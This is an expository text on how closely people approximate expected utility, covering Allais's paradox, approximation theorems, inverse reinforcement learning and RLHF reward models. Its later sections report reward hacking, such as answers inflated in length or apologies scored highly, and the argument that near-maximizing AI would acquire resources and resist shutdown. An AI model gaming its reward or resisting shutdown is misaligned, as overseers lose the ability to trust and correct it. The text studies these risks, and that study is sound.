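Quantal response equilibrium adds noise to players who otherwise maximize their expected payoffs. People may also depart from expected utility in systematic ways, and the best-known evidence comes from their choices between lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. To keep expected utility theory as an approximation, an economist has to measure how far people's choices are from satisfying its axioms and work out what follows if the distance is small.

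### The independence axiom and Allais's choices

The independence axiom concerns how people rank mixtures of lotteries. The mixture λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* gives lottery *p* with probability λ and lottery *r* otherwise. If someone likes *p* at least as much as *q*, the axiom requires her to like λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* at least as much as λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*, for any *r* and λ. The two mixtures differ only when *r* doesn't come up, in which case one gives *p* and the other gives *q*, so she has no obvious reason to change her ranking. Someone whose preferences satisfy this axiom and are also complete, transitive and continuous chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility.

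In 1979, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky reported a simple version of Allais's test in *Prospect Theory*. They asked 95 people to imagine two choices. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then took home about 3,000 a month. The first choice was between an 80% chance of 4,000 (A) and 3,000 for sure (B). The second was between a 20% chance of 4,000 (C) and a 25% chance of 3,000 (D). In the first choice, 80% took B, and in the second, 65% took C.

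This pattern violates the axiom, because C is a 25% chance of getting A, and D is a 25% chance of getting B. If *u*(0) is zero, someone who maximizes expected utility prefers B to A only if *u*(3,000) is more than 0.8*u*(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 shows that she must also prefer D to C. Economists call the reversal the common-ratio effect, because dividing the chances of winning in A and B by the same number gives the chances in C and D.

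Kahneman and Tversky also ran a test closer to Allais's original, and the result was even stronger. Respondents first chose between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the sure 2,400. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Now 83% chose the 33% chance of 2,500. At least 61% of the respondents made both choices, so the reversal was not just a result of people having different tastes.

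### How small a change removes the violation

Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, asked how much one would have to change the lotteries to make the violation disappear. They used a model from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, with parameters that other researchers had estimated from people's choices. An agent in this model values a chance *p* of winning *x* at *g*(*p*)*x*^0.54, where

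*g*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*)

Here *c* is 0.74, so *g* turns an 80% chance into a weight of 0.70 and a 20% chance into a weight of 0.25. The agent therefore prefers B to A and C to D, as most respondents did. But if D offers a 27% rather than a 25% chance of 3,000, she prefers D to C, and the reversal disappears.

The change is only two percentage points partly because C and D are almost tied in the model. The agent values C at 22.1 and D at 22.0, and a 25.3% chance of 3,000 would make her switch to D. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred C by a clearer margin. If we add enough logit noise to the model for the agent to choose B over A 80% of the time, she chooses C over D only about 51% of the time, whereas 65% of the respondents chose C. For those respondents, the change would probably have had to be larger.

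### From an almost-satisfied axiom to a nearby utility function

To show that expected utility is close to the agent's preferences in general, Chambers and Echenique need an axiom that holds approximately for all lotteries, because repairing one pair of choices isn't enough. Their main axiom concerns compound lotteries, whose prizes are themselves lotteries.

Suppose there are *d* + 1 prizes. For any lottery *p*, we can ask what chance α of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, the agent likes exactly as much as *p*. If her answers for *p*₀ and *p*₁ are α₀ and α₁, an expected-utility maximizer's answer for the mixture λ*p*₀ + (1 − λ)*p*₁ has to be λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁. Chambers and Echenique allow her actual answer, α, to differ from this by less than ε:

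|α − (λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁)| < ε

Their Theorem 1 states that if this holds for every mixture, and the agent's preferences meet some ordinary conditions such as continuity, there are two functions *u* and ℓ. The first, *u*, represents her actual preferences, and ℓ is an expected-utility function. They agree on every prize that she gets for certain, and for a lottery with *k* possible prizes,

|*u*(*p*) − ℓ(*p*)| < (*k* − 1)ε

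Since *k* is at most *d* + 1, the two functions are never as much as *d*ε apart.

The distance is meaningful only because both functions run from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. Otherwise we could make it as small as we liked by dividing both functions by a large enough number. On this scale, *u*(*p*) is the α that the agent gives for *p*, so a distance of 0.03 corresponds to a three-percentage-point chance of the best prize. The table applies this scale to the fitted model, with 4,000 as the best prize and 0 as the worst.

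| Lottery | Agent's utility *u* | Expected utility ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| A: 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| B: 3,000 for sure | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| C: 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| D: 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.198 | 0.234 |

The two functions differ only on D, by 0.037. For other chances of winning 3,000, the difference reaches about 0.07.

The prizes affect how much a given distance matters. If the best prize is $1 million and the agent values money in proportion to its amount, a distance of 0.01 is worth $10,000. An error of that size may be acceptable when predicting how she would invest an inheritance, but it makes the prediction useless for whether she will accept a $20 bet.

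The guarantee is weaker for lotteries with more prizes because the proof builds each lottery by adding one prize at a time. Each addition is a mixture, so it can add an error of up to ε. If ε is 0.02, the bound is 0.02 for a lottery with two prizes but 0.98 for one with 50, which is almost no constraint on functions whose values lie between 0 and 1.

We can tighten this bound by building the lottery in rounds, combining the prizes in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Each mixture averages the errors from its two sides, so the bound grows only with the number of rounds. Fifty prizes take six rounds, which gives a bound of 6ε, or 0.12. The bound still grows with the number of prizes, but much more slowly.

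The theorem also has a converse. If an agent's utility is within ε of an expected-utility function that has the same scale and agrees with it on certain prizes, she reduces compound lotteries correctly to within 4ε. So if an experimenter finds one mixture for which her answer is off by 0.2, no such expected-utility function can be closer than 0.05 to her utility.

Chambers and Echenique prove a similar theorem for the independence axiom itself. Suppose that whenever the agent is indifferent between *p* and *q*, she is also indifferent between α*p* + (1 − α)*r* and α′*q* + (1 − α′)*r* for some α′ within ε of α. Then her utility is within (*d* + 1)²ε of an expected-utility function. With three prizes, this bound is 9ε, compared with 2ε in Theorem 1. They don't know whether the theorem has a converse.

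Duhem had asked for this kind of proof. For a fixed number of prizes, the theorems go beyond continuity and also bound how sensitive the agent's utility is to violations of the axiom.

### What a nearby utility function predicts

Suppose that *u* and ℓ are never more than δ apart, and that a financial adviser uses ℓ to choose for the agent. He picks *p*, although her favourite is *q*. Since ℓ(*p*) is at least ℓ(*q*),

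*u*(*p*) ≥ ℓ(*p*) − δ ≥ ℓ(*q*) − δ ≥ *u*(*q*) − 2δ

She therefore loses at most 2δ by following his advice. The same argument with the functions swapped shows that her own choice is within 2δ of the best according to ℓ, so she nearly maximizes expected utility. In the table, an adviser who used ℓ would choose D over C. She would lose only about 0.002 by this choice, or a fifth of a percentage point in her chance of winning 4,000.

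But a prediction of her choice based on ℓ could be wrong. The theorem guarantees a correct prediction only when ℓ ranks one option above the other by more than 2δ. When the options are closer than that, she might choose either, however carefully we have measured ℓ. Utility varies continuously with the size of the violation of the axiom, but her choice switches abruptly from one option to the other at a tie, so even a small violation can reverse it when the options are close.

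The same problem arises when someone chooses an amount, such as how much of her savings to put into shares, because, as with the car park owner's price, amounts near the best one are almost as good.

How often expected utility fails to predict choices therefore depends on how often people face near-ties. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, simulated an agent who follows prospect theory and gave her 3,645 versions of the common-ratio problem, with prizes from 1 to 10 and various probabilities. She reversed her preference in 383 of them, about one in ten. In all 383, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payoff.

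Experimenters look for near-ties, because they learn nothing from a choice that everyone makes the same way. In Kahneman and Tversky's first choice, the gamble was worth 3,200 on average and the sure amount was 3,000. An economist who judged expected utility only by these experiments would underestimate how often it predicts correctly. But near-ties may be common in markets too, since sellers have a reason to charge close to the most that buyers will pay.

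### Unknown probabilities and delayed rewards

So far, the agent has known the probabilities. Chambers and Echenique also consider bets on events whose probabilities she isn't told, and measure her violations of independence in money. For simplicity, they assume that she cares only about the average payoff when she knows the probabilities. Suppose her value for an equal mixture of two bets is always within ε dollars of the average of her values for the two. Then some assignment of probabilities to the events gives every bet an average payoff within 2ε dollars of her value for it.

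This condition fails for maxmin expected utility, a well-known model of people who dislike unknown odds. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet by its average payoff under the least favourable chance in that range. A bet that pays $100 if it rains is worth $40 to her, and so is one that pays $100 if it stays dry. A combination of half of each bet pays $50 whatever the weather, so it is worth $50 to her rather than $40, a violation of $10. The violation grows in proportion to the stakes, reaching $100 when the bets pay $1,000, so no fixed number of dollars limits it.

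No single probability of rain approximates Ana's values to within a fixed number of dollars for bets of every size either. The best choice, 50%, is wrong by $10 for each of the $100 bets and by $100 for each of the $1,000 bets. However, the error is always 10% of the stakes, and it would fall to 1% if Ana narrowed her range to between 49% and 51%. If we measure the error in dollars, Simon's principle therefore holds for bets of any given size, but not for all sizes at once. Similarly, it held for repeated games of any given length, but not for all lengths at once.

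Chambers and Echenique show that violations at high stakes determine whether a uniform approximation exists. They give two examples from another model of attitudes to unknown odds, in which the agent's departure from expected utility fades as the stakes rise. Her values then stay within one unit of money of an expected-utility function, however high the stakes. But an agent whose ranking of bets doesn't change when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number either satisfies expected utility exactly or has violations that grow in proportion to the stakes, as Ana's do.

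For choices over time, the corresponding axiom is stationarity. Someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a year should also be indifferent between $100 in ten years and $110 in eleven. If the axiom holds exactly, a reward *t* years away is worth γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, for some fixed γ. Let *d*(*t*) be the agent's actual discount factor for a reward *t* years away. Chambers and Echenique show that if *d*(*s* + *t*) is always within a factor of 1 + ε of *d*(*s*)*d*(*t*), then

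|log(*d*(*t*)/γ^*t*)| ≤ ε

for some γ and every *t*. With an ε of 0.05, the exponential formula is right to within about 5%, even a century ahead.

The error doesn't build up over time because the axiom has to hold to within the same factor for long delays as for short ones. It does for someone who values anything delayed at 5% less but otherwise discounts exponentially. Her choices can still be unpredictable when two options are almost equally good to her. If she hardly discounts from one day to the next, she prefers $100 today to $103 tomorrow, but $103 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

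Many psychologists instead use a hyperbolic formula, such as *d*(*t*) = 1/(1 + 0.1*t*). For two delays of one year, *d*(2) differs from *d*(1)*d*(1) by less than 1%. For two delays of 50 years, *d*(100) is more than three times *d*(50)*d*(50). An exponential formula can stay close to this one for a few years, but none does so at all dates. An experimenter who tested stationarity only over short delays would not notice the difference.

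### Measuring people's distance from expected utility

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measured how far people's choices depart from expected utility. They used three online experiments with Dutch and American adults. Each participant divided a budget of points between two accounts 25 times, at different prices. The computer then picked one account, each with a 50% chance, and paid out the points in it.

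Their measure, *e*\*, is the smallest amount by which we have to adjust the prices to make all of a participant's choices consistent with expected utility and risk aversion. An *e*\* of 1 means we have to let her misjudge the ratio of the two prices by up to a factor of two. They proved that adjusting the probabilities, or how much she values money in each case, gives the same number.

Suppose a point costs $2 in the first account and $1 in the second, and someone buys 60 points in the first and 30 in the second. She could have swapped the two amounts, kept the same chances of every payoff and saved $30. To make her choice consistent with expected utility, we have to assume she thought the first account was no more expensive than the second, so her *e*\* is at least 1.

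Of the 3,724 participants, five satisfied the theory exactly. Among the rest, the median *e*\* was 2.7 in the Dutch experiment and 2.5 and 2.1 in the two American ones. The typical participant's choices therefore fit expected utility only if he or she misjudged relative prices by a factor of three to four. Younger people, people who were working, and those who did better on cognitive tests tended to be closer to expected utility.

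People can have an *e*\* this high without losing much by their choices. Someone who buys 51 points in the expensive account and 50 in the cheap one has an *e*\* of at least 1, although swapping the two amounts would save her only $1 out of $152. The measure also depends on a participant's worst choices. In one of the American experiments, 172 of the 1,119 participants had the same *e*\* of 3.59, because each needed the largest adjustment on the same budget, where one price was about 4.6 times the other. Echenique and colleagues recalculated *e*\* after dropping each participant's one or two worst choices, and found that this didn't change who tended to be closer to the theory.

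They also report a measure based on budgets, which is easier to interpret as a loss. It is the percentage by which we have to shrink a participant's budgets before her choices are at least as good as anything she could still afford. In the same American experiment, the median participant's choices were consistent with some utility function after an 11% reduction, but consistent with expected utility only after a 27% reduction. This measure is also sensitive to a few bad choices, but it is hard to say that choices requiring a 27% reduction almost satisfy the theory.

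A statistical test was more favourable to expected utility, rejecting it for at most 30% of the Dutch participants and 11% and 21% of the American ones. But the test treats violations as the result of misperceived prices, and the rejection rate depends heavily on how large those misperceptions are allowed to be. If people pass only when we suppose that they misread a graph by a factor of three, passing isn't good evidence that they are close to expected utility.

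### Whether the departures are systematic

Critics of expected utility hold that people depart from it in a consistent direction, which random noise can't explain. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) wrote that experiments with both real and hypothetical payoffs had confirmed the main violations. The common-ratio effect also appears with prizes other than money. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred a certain one-week tour of England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy, but 67% preferred a 5% chance of the longer tour to a 10% chance of the shorter one.

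Random errors in comparing options can produce part of the effect even when people maximize expected utility. Dividing all the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility between the options by four, so errors change more choices. With logit errors, a population that chooses B over A 80% of the time should choose D over C only about 59% of the time. The economist Graham Loomes made this point in 2005. In 2024, Christina McGranaghan and her colleagues showed that such errors bias the usual test, which counts any fall from the first percentage to the second as evidence against expected utility. They instead asked people how much money would be as good as each gamble, and found no systematic common-ratio effect.

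Noise of this kind can move the percentage towards 50% but not past it. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, only 35% chose D. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a stricter test, which rejects expected utility only if the majority switches sides. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% show the common-ratio effect on this test and 7% show the reverse. On average, 67% of people chose the sure amount in the first choice and 48% chose the corresponding option in the second, a much smaller change than in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment.

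In McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, which used a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases under the stricter test. The critics therefore seem right that the effect is real and usually goes in one direction in the cases experimenters have traditionally chosen. But those cases don't show that it is large or common elsewhere.

Defenders of expected utility can explain more of the data by allowing each person's errors to vary freely between choices. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory. This permissive standard rejected expected utility in only three of them, while the stricter test rejected it in 9,727. As with quantal response, fitting the data is only weak evidence for a theory that allows any pattern of errors.

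Chambers and Echenique suggest finding ε by asking people which options they like equally, but an ε measured this way may be a poor guide to how closely people's choices fit expected utility, because their valuations may not match their choices. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that noise and differences between people can explain most of the mismatches in earlier experiments. But when they used data on the same people's choices and valuations, and assumed that tastes and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The mismatches had no consistent direction overall.

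A systematic departure from the axioms can still be small. Air resistance always slows a falling ball, for example, but the vacuum law is a good approximation for short drops. Errors in the same direction add up, though, as they did when firms ignored a rise in the money supply, so a small bias that everyone shares could matter more to an insurance company than large random errors.

Chambers and Echenique's distance can also be small when departures from expected utility are large in proportion to what is at stake. Kahneman and Tversky found that 86% of people preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. Expected utility requires a person who prefers the lottery for 3,000 in the first case to prefer it in the second. On a scale where 6,000 for sure is worth 1, a 0.1% chance of it is worth 0.001. An expected-utility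 function could therefore be within 0.001 of someone's utility for every lottery and still not predict which of the two low-probability lotteries she would choose. In the fitted model, *g* gives a 0.1% chance a weight of 0.006. That is only 0.005 more than expected utility gives it, but six times as much, which could greatly affect what someone would pay to insure against a rare disaster.

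## Inferring a person's goals from nearly rational behaviour

An economist with a good estimate of someone's utility function can use it to predict her choices. Developers of AI systems often have to infer values from choices instead. They want a system to do what people value, but people can rarely write this down precisely, so the system estimates it from what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system finds the reward function, a numerical score of outcomes, that best explains people's behaviour on the assumption that they are roughly rational. For this to work, something like Simon's principle has to hold in reverse, so that the inferred rewards are close to people's real ones if people come close enough to the assumed model of rationality.

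### From choices to rewards

The usual model is the logit rule, which researchers in this field call Boltzmann rationality. They write it with a rationality parameter β in place of 1/μ, so the probability of an option with reward *R* is proportional to exp(β*R*), and a higher β means less noise. With two options, A and B, the formula gives

*R*_A − *R*_B = (1/β) ln(*P*_A/*P*_B)

Suppose Nadia has tea rather than coffee on 73% of mornings. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so if β is 1, tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee. If β is 2, it is worth only 0.5 more. A system that assumes the wrong β gets every such difference wrong by the same factor, so it still ranks drinks, gambles and longer plans correctly. The error matters mainly if the system has to compare Nadia's rewards with something on another scale, such as someone else's rewards.

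Nadia's inconsistency is useful here. If she had tea every morning, the system would learn that she prefers it but not by how much.

The ranking is reliable only if β is the same for all her choices. Suppose β is 2 in the morning, when she is alert, and 0.5 in the evening, when she picks cocoa over coffee 65% of the time. Tea is then worth 0.5 more than coffee, and cocoa 1.2 more. A system that assumes a β of 1 throughout puts tea 1 above coffee and cocoa only 0.6 above it, so it wrongly ranks tea above cocoa.

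A systematic bias can reverse even a single comparison. Suppose β is 1 and Nadia likes coffee better than tea by 0.5, but the tea stands at the front of the cupboard, which affects her choices as much as an extra reward of 1.5. She then has tea 73% of the time, and the system infers that she likes tea better by 1. Watching her for more mornings only makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. If the position effect behind the same choices were 0.2, she would like tea better by 0.8, and the inferred ranking would be correct. The error in the inferred difference equals the bias, so Simon's principle holds in this simple case with a sensitivity of 1.

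The sensitivity can be much higher if we measure the error by how often she makes each choice. When she has tea about 73% of the time, a change of one percentage point changes the inferred difference by about 0.05. But if she has tea 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the inferred difference rises from 4.6 to 6.9. So a system that is slightly wrong about how often careful people make mistakes can badly misjudge how much they care.

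### How accurate the model of a person has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this problem in general in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the gap between a person's real behaviour and the assumed model using relative entropy, which Frigg and colleagues had used to compare forecasts for the fish pond.

Hong and colleagues first show that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour can still badly mislead the system about their goals. For any model and any set of observed choices, they could construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

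In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the system must infer whether she prefers high or low numbers. She behaves exactly as the model assumes, except that if she prefers low numbers, she is also strongly attracted to a tiny interval around 1. If the system sees her pick 1, it concludes that she prefers high numbers. But suppose the interval is a trillionth of the range wide, and she is a billion times more likely to pick a number in it than the model assumes. She would still pick from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the system would have to be very unlucky to see only that choice. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

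Their second result gives a condition under which the error stays under control. Take the logarithm of the probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters θ. It has to curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(*c*/2)θ², for some fixed *c* above zero. Mathematicians call this strong log-concavity. If it holds for both the model and the person's real behaviour, the average squared error in θ is at most

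(2/*c*) × relative entropy

The system picks the parameters that make the person's choices most probable. With plenty of data, no model can fit those choices better on average than her real behaviour does, so the inferred parameters fit better than the true ones by at most the relative entropy. Because of the curvature, if the true parameters are a distance *e* from the inferred ones, they fit worse by at least *ce*²/2, so *ce*²/2 can't exceed the relative entropy.

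This bounds the squared error, so the error could grow with the square root of the relative entropy. But when differences in probability are small, relative entropy grows with their square, so the error in the reward is at most roughly proportional to those differences.

For Nadia's tea and coffee, *c* is the smallest value of *P*(1 − *P*) that the system has to allow for. It is 0.09 if she picks each drink at least 10% of the time, but about 0.001 if she might pick one only 0.1% of the time. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who rarely make mistakes.

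The condition can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze in which going up is best if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. When the person goes up, the reward could be in either range, and a slight error in the system's model could determine which range the system infers.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in three simulated grids, where a person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1. She had to avoid lava, and at each step she had a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. The system had to infer the value of the goal. When the simulated person underestimated the chance of a wrong move, or cared too little about the future, the error in the inferred value grew gradually with the gap between her behaviour and the model.

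In the video game Lunar Lander, the system had to infer the landing pad's position. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them and mixed its behaviour with near-optimal play in different proportions to get increasingly accurate models. The more accurate the model, the closer the inferred position was to the true one.

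These experiments are more informative than the theoretical bound, which can be very loose. If a person's discount factor is 0.97 and the system assumes 0.98, Hong and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 500 on the relative entropy in the grids, which rules out almost nothing. But each experiment had only one unknown number, and the models in Lunar Lander improved because the researchers mixed in the right answer, whereas someone modelling a real person has to guess which way to change the model.

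### Wrong discounting and wrong odds

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong assumptions a system can make and still get the right answer from unlimited data. A system that assumes the Boltzmann model can correctly identify the best course of action as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. To rank all possible plans correctly, the system can be wrong only about β. If it instead assumes that people always act optimally, that assumption must be exactly right.

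None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes). But Skalse and Abate presumed that if these were only slightly wrong, the inferred reward would still lead to similar behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that this presumption, an instance of Simon's principle, is false.

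A holiday on credit illustrates their argument. Nadia can go now and repay the loan in a year, and she turns the offer down 73% of the time. The system assumes a discount factor of 0.99, so that a cost next year counts for 99% as much as one today. It concludes that the offer is worth −1 to her. Two explanations fit equally well:

- The holiday is worth 9 and the repayment costs 10.1, since 9 − 0.99 × 10.1 is about −1.
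- The holiday is worth 98 and the repayment costs 100, since 98 − 0.99 × 100 = −1.

Suppose her real discount factor is 0.97. On the first explanation, the offer is worth −0.8 to her, so she should still refuse. On the second, it is worth 98 − 97 = +1, so a system that inferred these rewards and then used her real discount factor would book a holiday she doesn't want.

Wrong probabilities cause the same problem. If a fast journey is worth 21 and getting stranded is worth −179, a shortcut is worth +1 on average when the chance of getting stranded is 10%, and −1 when it is 11%.

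In both examples, large gains and losses nearly cancel. An error of 0.02 in the discount factor matters for the holiday because the repayment is a hundred times as large as the net value of the offer. If the repayment were only ten times as large, the error would change the net value by only a fifth and could not reverse the choice. But if the system may infer rewards of any size, no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might help, though the remaining ones must then include the person's real reward function.

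One measure of the distance between two reward functions is how differently they rank plans. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and close to 0.5 for most pairs of unrelated reward functions. If the distance is small, pursuing one reward function instead of the other can lose only a small share of the difference in reward between the best and worst plans. With even a slight error in the discount factor or the dynamics, a system that infers a person's reward function can't guarantee that its distance from the true one is below 0.5.

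Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between the parameters instead, because parameters of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but can represent opposite preferences. The objection is fair if someone will use the reward function to make decisions, though a person who is nearly indifferent loses little when a system gets her preference wrong. The two teams' results are compatible because Skalse and Abate's theorems are about the worst case among all reward functions. Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one unknown reward each, so large unknown rewards could not cancel each other out. A system that infers many rewards at once is more exposed to the worst case.

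Even a perfect model of the person isn't enough if the system will act in a new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that none of the standard models can guarantee good behaviour when the dynamics or the discount factor change. One remedy is to watch the person in more than one environment. If Nadia could repay the loan after two years instead of one, she would be almost indifferent to the offer under the second explanation, but would refuse it about as often as before under the first.

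In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method that chooses the environments in which a person's behaviour would reveal the most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. They also proved that inference with a wrong model can still work well. If the person behaves exactly as someone with slightly different rewards would, the inferred reward leads to behaviour about as good as her own in the environments the system can choose from, apart from errors due to limited data. More demonstrations do not remove the shortfall in her own behaviour, but it can be very small. In their setting, the loss from a wrong β grows with the square of the error, as the car park owner's loss did.

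Most earlier work is also limited by its assumption that a person's way of choosing is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and infers rewards from someone who is still learning what to do.

### Separating goals from mistakes

A wrong β is harmless only if it has the right sign. With a β of −1, the formula describes a person who tends to pick the worse option, so we would infer from Nadia's mornings that she likes coffee better than tea by 1. Her choices fit this account exactly as well as they fit the one with a β of 1.

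Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They described a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Watching her in more environments need not help, because a planner can account for her behaviour there too.

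Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't identify a person's goals by preferring the simplest explanation of her behaviour, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well. Reversing both the rewards and the planner takes only a few extra words of description, so the explanation that she pursues her goals sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that she has the opposite goals and systematically defeats them. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that she wants nothing and happens to act as she does. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without a full proof, that any reasonable account of human goals and biases is more complicated than these.

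A system therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from behaviour alone. For Simon's principle, this means nobody can check from people's choices alone whether they are close to rational. Simon wanted researchers to study how people decide as well as what they choose. That would provide more evidence, but someone would still have to judge which steps in a person's thinking were errors.

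### Optimizing a slightly wrong reward

Developers of language models use the same approach on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict, usually with the logit formula, which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model can be accurate on the answers people compared and still lead to bad results at this last step.

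Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in a thousand is a rambling apology of average quality, which the reward model scores at 10. It scores every other answer perfectly, so it ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly. The table shows what happens if the system generates several answers and gives the one with the highest score.

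| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality | Quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0 | 3.9 |

A system that picks the highest-scoring answer favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. The more answers it searches, the more likely it is to find an overrated one. Apologies become a problem when the number of answers searched times the share that are apologies approaches 1, much as a small doubt about the other player mattered in the prisoner's dilemma once there were enough rounds. A rare enough error does little harm if the amount of search is fixed, but any error that can occur will become a problem with enough search.

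Training has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how it shifts the distribution of the model's answers towards ones unlike those people compared, where their preferences put few constraints on the score. Gao and colleagues documented this pattern in 2023. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarizes their results, the gap between the score and true quality grows predictably with the amount of optimization, and quality eventually falls.

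Recent cases closely resemble the example. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's average score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while a separate measure of true quality stayed near zero. Its answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

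Developers commonly limit the damage by penalizing the model for departing from its original behaviour, again measured by relative entropy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that if very large errors are rare enough, as on a bell curve, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise as high as we like. If such errors are more common, the model can get an enormous score without improving.

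Suppose the original model gives a useless answer once in a billion times, and the reward model overrates that answer by a million points. If the model instead gives it once in a thousand times, the average score rises by 1,000 points, but the relative entropy rises by only about 0.013. The penalty therefore hardly changes, and 99.9% of the answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of such extreme errors when they tested existing reward models, but warned that future ones might have them.

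Developers can also correct the reward model during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it repeatedly on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers like those the language model now produces. This clearly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This should help most when the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same comparisons that apologies are good, they will agree, and the system will keep apologizing.

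## AI systems that roughly maximize expected utility

A system that learns rewards from people's behaviour has to assume that people are roughly rational. Some researchers make a similar assumption about advanced AI systems and use it to predict what those systems will do. Their argument has three steps:

1. Capable AI systems will avoid plainly wasteful choices.
2. They will therefore come close to maximizing expected utility.
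3. They will therefore behave roughly as the theory predicts for exact maximizers.

Some of these predictions are alarming. An exact maximizer would probably try to acquire resources and to stop people from shutting it down, because having more resources and staying switched on would help with almost any goal. The philosopher Adam Bales traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later developed it.

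AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates what "wasteful" means here with someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If she has an apple, she will pay a cent to swap it for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She then has the same fruit and is three cents poorer. Someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility can't lose money in this way.

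No real system could satisfy the axioms in every situation it might face. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that exact maximization takes an impractical amount of computation once the agent describes the world in enough detail. But he suggests that a system could approximate it, and that expected utility theory would be "a good (if imperfect) model" of such a system. He doesn't argue for the claim about the model, which applies Simon's principle to AI. Whether the claim is true depends on what "approximate" means.

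### How strong the pressure against waste is

Bales doubts that capable systems will avoid all wasteful choices. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Of three directors, two may prefer plan X to Y, two Y to Z, and two Z to X. Boards still vote this way despite fierce competition between companies. Few outsiders can charge a board for each switch around the circle, and those who want its money can get it more easily in other ways, such as by lying. Developers might likewise do better to teach an AI system about fraud than to remove every inconsistency from its preferences.

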